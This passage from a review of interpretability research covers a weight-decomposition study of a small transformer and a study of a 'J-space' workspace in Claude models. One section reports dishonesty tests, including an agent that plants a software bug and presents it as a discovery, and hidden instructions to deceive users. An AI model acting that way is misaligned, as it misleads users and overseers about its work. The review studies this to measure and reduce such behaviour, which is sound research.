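| Removed | Removed | 2 |
| Removed | Present | −3 |
| Present | Removed | 7 |

The simple test covers only the second row, so it would count both pieces as unimportant even though each has a large effect. The adversary would soon find the third or fourth row, and training would then have to raise the importance of both pieces or change the pieces.

A more extreme decomposition, similar to the lookup table in Sutter and colleagues' proof, would have a made-up component for every training text, each producing the right output for its own text. It would pass the simple test perfectly and reveal nothing about the model. It would fail the stricter test, where components for other texts can be partly present, because those components would interfere. For the same reason, the method has little to gain from feature splitting. The stricter test also makes it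 possible to combine explanations. If one set of components explains the output on one text and another set explains it on a second, both sets together should still work on either text.

However, an unrestricted adversary would make the test too strict. Suppose a model has 1,000 idle circuits in superposition, half of which shift an output by +0.01 and half by −0.01, so that their effects cancel. An adversary that removes only the negative ones shifts the output by 5, although each circuit has little effect on its own. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same removals for every text in a batch when they evaluate a decomposition, so that it has to exploit systematic faults instead of noise in one text. They say they don't know how much robustness a good decomposition should have.

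### A four-layer language model in 9,972 pieces

The researchers applied the method to a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, which they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of texts. They decomposed all 24 weight tables in its attention layers and MLPs but left out the embeddings. Based on the dimensions they report, the network that estimates importance has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model. People can interpret the pieces without understanding this network, but the claim that a piece is unnecessary on a given token comes from it.

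Of the 38,912 pieces available in training, 9,972 remained live, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. About 205 had some importance on a typical token. The number in use hardly changed when the researchers halved, doubled or quadrupled the number available, whereas the transcoders they trained for comparison used more latents whenever they had more.

The table shows how well the model predicted text when it ran on the pieces. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The last column expresses the loss as a share of the original training, so 10 per cent means the model did only as well as it had after a tenth of its training.

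| Weights used | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

When the loss rises from 2.71 to 3.02, the typical probability the model gives the right token falls from 6.7 to 4.9 per cent. Language models improve quickly at first and then very slowly, so even this small decline undoes about nine tenths of the training. The pieces that the method marks as important thus account for what the model learned early and miss much of what it learned later. Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one other study that reports this measure, in which a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents recovered 10 per cent of the training when it replaced one layer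 of GPT-4.

The results with an adversary are worse. As it gets more steps to refine its choice of removals, the divergence from the original output rises steeply:

| Steps of the adversary | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

With natural logarithms, a divergence of 0.83 means that the tokens the original model expected have become less likely by a factor of a little over two, on a geometric average. At 25.3, the factor is about 100 billion. So removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces destroys the model's output. The researchers suggest this may not matter in practice if nobody is likely to remove those combinations. That is a reasonable defence for someone who edits the model, but a weaker one for the claim that the supposedly unimportant pieces play no part in the computation. The researchers think much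 greater robustness is possible.

### Comparison with transcoders

For the same number of active elements, the pieces reproduced the model's four MLPs with less loss than transcoders did. This held under three ways of counting elements, which matters because a piece, an ordinary transcoder latent and a latent that writes to several layers differ in size. But the comparison favoured the pieces, because they were trained to reproduce the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce the output of each MLP.

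Bushnaq and colleagues then trained transcoders on the final output too, and the pieces' advantage disappeared. Given the original model's activations as input, the best transcoders raised the loss by about 0.2, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for the pieces. When each of these transcoders instead received activations containing the errors of the transcoders before it, the loss rose by about 3. Transcoders trained with such errors failed when given the original activations, apparently because they had learned to correct each other's mistakes instead of reproducing the MLPs. The pieces did about equally well with either input. They use the model's own weights and activation functions, so they have less freedom to learn a different calculation.

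The researchers also tested whether the pieces respond to coherent sets of texts. They showed a language model several examples on which a piece was important and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. After they discarded importance values below 0.1, the pieces scored about as well as ordinary transcoder latents. Weight decomposition is therefore not clearly easier to interpret than the older methods, but it stays closer to the original network and also applies to attention.

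### Jobs shared between attention heads

Researchers usually treat an attention head as one unit, but several heads in a layer can share a task. Each head uses its query weights to compute a query from the current token, and its key weights to compute a key from each earlier token. The better the query matches a key, the more strongly the head attends to that earlier token. A component of the query or key weights can span all the heads in its layer, and in this model most components did.

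One of the second layer's six heads directed about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token, so interpretability researchers would normally call it the previous-token head. Bushnaq and colleagues found one query piece and one key piece that were important on nearly every token and matched most strongly over short distances, in this head and in others. When they removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had given them much attention. Removing any other query piece had no noticeable effect. This is better evidence that the heads share the piece than the spread of its weights alone, because a piece can have weights in a head without affecting what that head does. The unit in this case is a pair of pieces that spans several heads.

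A more selective example involves verbs such as "is" and "seems". One query piece responds to most of these verbs, but it is usually important only if "it", "there" or "here" came before, as in "there is a problem". Two key pieces respond to those earlier words, one to "it" and the other mainly to "there". Together, the three pieces detect such phrases, though not very accurately. A verb late in a text can match an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence.

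### The princess's crown and the surprised face

To follow a calculation through the whole model, the researchers used the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. Again using an adversary, they kept only the pieces that this prediction needed, which left 150. They then estimated from gradients how strongly each piece influenced the others.

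Two pathways contributed most. In one, pieces in the first layer's MLP respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries the information that she is female to the position of "lost". Removing the last piece of this pathway from the original model changed its top prediction to "his". In the other pathway, MLP pieces respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely.

Without the adversary, the same procedure kept only six pieces, almost exactly the main ones in these two pathways. With just these six, the model gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model did, but the probability fell below 0.0005 when the adversary could partly restore the other pieces. The six pieces are enough to produce "her" in isolation, but they don't suppress the pieces that favour other words. The replication of Gao and colleagues' study of sparse transformers raised a similar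 concern about circuits that researchers find by freezing everything else. Even the 150-piece circuit is incomplete, since the adversary could reduce its probability for "her" to 0.443.

The circuit for "The prince lost his crown" had 160 pieces, 95 of which were also in the first circuit. The six-piece version of this circuit predicted "his" even for the princess, which suggests that the model uses "his" by default and changes it when something indicates a woman. This hypothesis came from comparing circuits rather than from the label of any single piece.

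If a piece has the role its label describes, changing what it writes should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly respond to colons elsewhere. They kept the read direction of one of these pieces and replaced its write direction with the one that makes the letter "o" more likely. The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

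The researchers compared the manual edit with LoRA, a common way of training a small change to a model's weights. With ten training examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed the rest of the data more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The manual edit needed no training examples, but the researchers say they picked a task that suited it, because the model had pieces that dealt almost exclusively with emoticons. They also used the edited piece to find LoRA's training examples, so the decomposition helped LoRA too.

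### From pieces to high-level units

A rank-one piece belongs to a single weight table, which makes it small for a high-level unit. Even a simple job in an MLP needs one piece to read the input and another to write the result. In the toy networks, the researchers knew which pieces belonged together. For the language model, they wrote a clustering procedure that starts with every piece in its own group and merges groups to shorten the total description. With k groups, the length is

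sum over all groups of s × (log₂k + α × r)

where s is the number of tokens on which a group is important and r is the number of pieces in it. The term log₂k is the number of bits it takes to name one group out of k, and α sets the cost of having to examine larger groups.

Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so that naming one takes 10 bits. Two pieces are each important on 100 tokens, and on 80 of these they are important together, so one or both are important on 120 tokens. If α is 1, the description length is 200 × (10 + 1) = 2,200 for the separate pieces and 120 × (10 + 2) = 1,440 for the merged group, so the procedure merges them. If α is 25, the lengths are 200 × (10 + 25) = 7,000 and 120 × (10 + 50) = 7,200, so the procedure keeps them separate. The size of the units depends on a number that the researcher chooses, much as the size of a sparse autoencoder affects how finely it divides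 features. Bushnaq and colleagues did not test many values of α, and they rarely used the groups because they found most single pieces interpretable.

Some groups made sense. One contained a piece from the second layer's attention and two from the third's, all of which responded mainly to opening angle brackets. But the procedure counts only how often pieces are important on the same token. The query piece for "is" and the key piece for "it" do one job together, but on different tokens, so this count gives no basis for grouping them. The researchers found that unit by hand. They also found pieces with more than one job, such as one on the princess pathway that responded to women's names and apparently also to scientific writing.

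Minimum description length depends on whether one describes the whole model or what it does on a single token, so it doesn't settle which units are right. Each piece takes between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers to describe, so all 9,972 pieces take between 15 and 38 million. The original weights number about 28 million, so the complete list is not clearly shorter than the model. The description is shorter for individual tokens, where 205 pieces amount to less than 3 per cent of those weights. Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that a short list of weights does not guarantee a simple calculation, since the nonlinear steps can combine the pieces in complicated ways. Their circuits record how strongly one piece influences another, but one couldn't compute the model's output from a circuit alone.

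Different random starts produced rather different pieces. On average, a piece's read or write direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with its closest match in another run. Ordinary single-layer transcoders reached 0.81, while transcoders trained on the final output, as the pieces were, reached 0.44. The researchers doubt that this matters much. A network may allow many equally faithful decompositions. If so, two runs could disagree without either being wrong, and a claim about a particular piece would need support from interventions like the edit.

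The toy networks had known mechanisms to recover, but a language model does not. Bushnaq and colleagues grant that one must first accept the philosophical assumption that real networks have mechanisms of this kind. They also assume that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input, since otherwise it would have no separable parts to find. The model's loss rises modestly when it runs on 205 pieces per token, which supports the second assumption, but the removals that the adversary found after 160 steps show that the remaining pieces still have some effect.

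## Finding the reportable content of a large language model

Bushnaq and colleagues first divided a model's weights into pieces and then worked out what the pieces did. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic instead started with a job, holding content that a model can put into words, and looked for the part of the model that does it.

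Gurnee and colleagues took the idea from neuroscience. According to Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, the brain contains many specialised processes, such as those for recognising faces or keeping one's balance, that run in parallel and without awareness. They share a workspace, a store of limited capacity whose contents are available to all of them. A person can therefore talk about these contents, reason with them and use them for new tasks. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, write that being conscious of something means only that it has entered this workspace. Gurnee and colleagues test only what the workspace does and take no position on whether models have experiences.

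### The J-lens and the J-space

The researchers look for directions in the residual stream that make the model more likely to produce a given word, either immediately or later in the text. Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table that records how much a small change in each input of a function changes each output. For each layer ℓ, they do the following:

1. Run the model on a text and use backpropagation to calculate how a small change in the residual stream h at one position, t, would change the final residual stream at that position and every later one, t′.
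2. Average the resulting tables over all these positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each.
3. Multiply the average by W_U, the model's own table for turning the final residual stream into a score for every token.

In symbols, the average is

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a J-lens vector, a direction corresponding to one token. Comparing a set of activations with all these vectors gives a ranked list of words.

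The averaging is meant to remove effects that are specific to one context. Suppose a small step in one direction raises the score of "spider" in one text and lowers it equally in another. A step in a second direction raises it in both. The first direction's effects cancel in the average, leaving only the effect of the second.

A model's vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors together can reach practically any point in activation space. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the J-space to points that can be reached by adding at most k J-lens vectors with non-negative weights. For k = 2, the vectors for "spider" and "web" define a wedge between their two directions, and the J-space consists of all such wedges. They usually set k at 25 or less, which they call a somewhat arbitrary choice. The J-space part of a set of activations is the nearest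 point in the J-space, and the remainder is everything else.

Most of the results are for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 25 evenly spaced layers numbered from 0 to 100 by depth. The researchers repeated key tests on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and on Opus 4.5. In Sonnet's middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors were typically active at once. They never explained more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions explained.

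### Replacing the contents

To replace one concept with another, the researchers swap the amounts of two J-lens vectors in the model's activations. If the activations contain five units of the "soccer" vector and one of the "rugby" vector, the swap leaves one unit of "soccer" and five of "rugby", and everything at right angles to both vectors stays the same. When the researchers asked Sonnet to think of a sport and then name it, it answered "Soccer" without the swap and "Rugby" with it.

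This alone shows little, because J-lens vectors are by definition directions that affect words. The researchers therefore also built concept vectors without the J-lens, by averaging activations on prompts about each concept. They split each vector into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped each part separately in two kinds of task. One was the naming task, where they scaled all changes to the same size. The other was answering questions that require an unspoken intermediate step. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", for example, that step is "spider", and replacing it with "ant" should change the answer from 8 to 6.

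| What the researchers swapped | Naming: new item among the five likeliest answers | Two-step questions: predicted new answer |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space content held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance of a typical vector in the naming task and 10 to 15 per cent in the questions, yet it produced most of the effect. The last row suggests that the rest of the vector works mainly by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space.

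Swapping the intermediate concept (such as "spider") took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer (such as "8"), so the model apparently uses the concept before it has the answer. If the "spider" swap changed the answer directly, because the "spider" vector contains a little of "8", both swaps should work at the same depth.

A workspace should also make the same content available for different purposes. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China" in the model's J-space during questions about France's capital, language and continent, the model gave the answers for China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the predicted answer in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of the 48 for numbers at normal strength. Either the model handles small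 numbers outside the J-space, or it represents them along directions that the J-lens misses.

### What the model can do without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues next looked for tasks in which the model uses the same information without the J-space. They gave Sonnet a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model said French when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. The results were similar for eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all the tasks, so its presence did not show whether the model was using it, and a successful probe doesn't show this either.

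In another experiment, the length of a line of text entered the J-space only when Sonnet had to report it. A model has to keep track of this length to break lines at the right width. While Sonnet was continuing a text, no numbers for the length appeared in the J-lens, and changing any count in the forties to one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the line's length, numbers appeared, and the same change turned the answer from 46 to 65.

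The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to produce. This changed most predictions on ordinary text much less than it changed answers to two-step questions, where the strongest version reduced accuracy almost to zero. In tests on 14 tasks, the model still did well at answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and grammar, and finding answers in a passage. It fell well below the smaller Haiku on trivia questions, analogies, summaries, translation and sonnets. The trivia result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own summary of the research, which lists "recalling simple facts" among the things that do not involve the J-space.

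The researchers interpret the difference as one between automatic and flexible tasks. Removing directions for words may instead mainly make it harder to compose an answer, since most of the tasks the model could still do require only a choice or a quotation. One result counts against this explanation, because performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, even though writing them out takes more composing. Presumably the written steps replaced content that the model would otherwise have kept in the J-space.

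The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space also risks being circular. Gurnee and colleagues can't predict which tasks will need the J-space, and they suggest that "automatic" could be defined as not depending on it. Under that definition, the claim would be true whatever the experiments found.

### Structural signs of a workspace

The J-lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the model. From about layer 38 to layer 92, it lists abstract concepts that persist over several tokens, and in the last few layers it lists the next token. The researchers chose the later boundary after looking at the data. They don't know whether the early layers lack such content or the J-lens fails to read it.

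**Limited capacity.** Sonnet read lists of 80 words, and the researchers counted how many list words were in the J-lens at each comma. When the words were unrelated, the middle layers together held about six of the words already read, with only one or two in any single layer. When the words came from one category, nearly the whole list was present after the first few words, including words the model had not yet read. The 25 active vectors may therefore represent only a few ideas. When the category changed, the old words disappeared within a few tokens.

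**Broadcasting.** In the middle layers, the next MLP amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. Some of this is expected, because the J-lens picks out directions that later layers respond to. An experiment on attention heads is more informative. The researchers identified the 1 per cent of heads in these layers that best relayed J-lens vectors from one token to another. They then told the model that its activations might contain an implanted thought, added the vector for a concept such as "lightning" and asked what it detected. The model named the concept in 54 per cent of trials normally and in 9 per cent without these heads. Removing random heads instead did not lower the rate. On ordinary text, removing the selected heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5 per cent of positions.

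These measurements support the claim that some content is more widely available than the rest. The theory also requires separate specialised processes that share the workspace, but Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence of clearly separated processes outside the J-space.

### A prediction about training

The workspace interpretation implies that a model reasons silently with the same representations it uses to talk. If so, training it to talk differently about a situation should change how it acts in it. Gurnee and colleagues took unfinished tasks, added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and trained Haiku to answer with ethical reflections. They did not train it on how to continue the tasks.

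They then tested the model without asking any such question. In one test, it had to summarise work in which an agent had planted a software bug and presented it as a discovery. Training lowered its average dishonesty score (from 0 to 1) from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "ethical" and "truth" had become more active in the J-space, and removing 176 vectors for such words raised the score to 0.22. The same removal did not affect the original model. In a second test, which involved hidden instructions to deceive users, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, but removing the vectors raised it only to 0.23, so some of the improvement probably depended on something else.

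### Responses from outside the team

Dehaene and Naccache welcome the study as a landmark but list several differences from the brain. One concerns ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of content into the human workspace. The first draft of the study had not tested for this, so Gurnee and colleagues added an experiment in which they blended the input vectors of two country names. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38, they were usually close to the activations for one country or the other. This resembles ignition, but the activations outside the J-space also switched, only slightly later and less sharply, so the effect is not specific to the proposed workspace.

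A second difference is capacity, since people can hold only three or four items in mind. The experiment with word lists partly addresses this. The researchers also asked Sonnet to hold two things in mind while it copied a sentence. Two concepts appeared at the same token about as often as expected by chance, but a concept and the answer to a sum rarely did. Competition for space therefore seems to depend on the task, and Dehaene and Naccache say it is unclear whether Sonnet's limits resemble human ones.

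They also point out that the brain sustains its workspace through loops between regions, while a transformer passes information through its layers only once per token. They and Gurnee et al. both think the sequence of layers and the model's ability to read its own output may partly make up for the lack of loops.

Four researchers on AI consciousness, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models from this kind of research. But they are uncertain about parts of the case for a workspace, and very uncertain whether language models have experiences. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. Anthropic invited all of these responses, and Dehaene and Naccache were assessing an application of their own theory. Most of the evidence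 still comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

### A role with changing contents

Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) points out that Anthropic had already traced hidden reasoning steps in a language model. The units in that work had fixed contents, such as the group of features for Texas, but the J-space may hold "spider" at one token and "forty" at another. Both belong to it because the model can report them, reason with them or pass them on.

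In a computer program, the J-space would correspond to memory that many subroutines can read, rather than a variable with one meaning, like the total in a summing loop. Each J-lens vector has a fixed meaning, much like a sparse feature, but the vectors share a role. A subspace defined by one task, like those Saha and colleagues found, could not provide evidence of such a role, because that evidence has to come from many contents and many uses.

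The comparison with memory is imperfect because the model recomputes the contents of the J-space at each token, whereas a register keeps its value until an instruction changes it. The J-space does not have to preserve information from earlier tokens because attention can fetch it.

The J-lens probably captures this shared store only roughly. It has no single vector for "blackmail", which the model splits into several tokens, so the word shows up as "black". It also returns an unstructured list. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" may all be on the list, but nothing in it connects the number to the legs. McCoy and colleagues' pairs of content and role could make that connection. Gurnee and colleagues have not found the mechanism that selects what enters the J-space, although their experiments show that the question the model is asked affects the selection.
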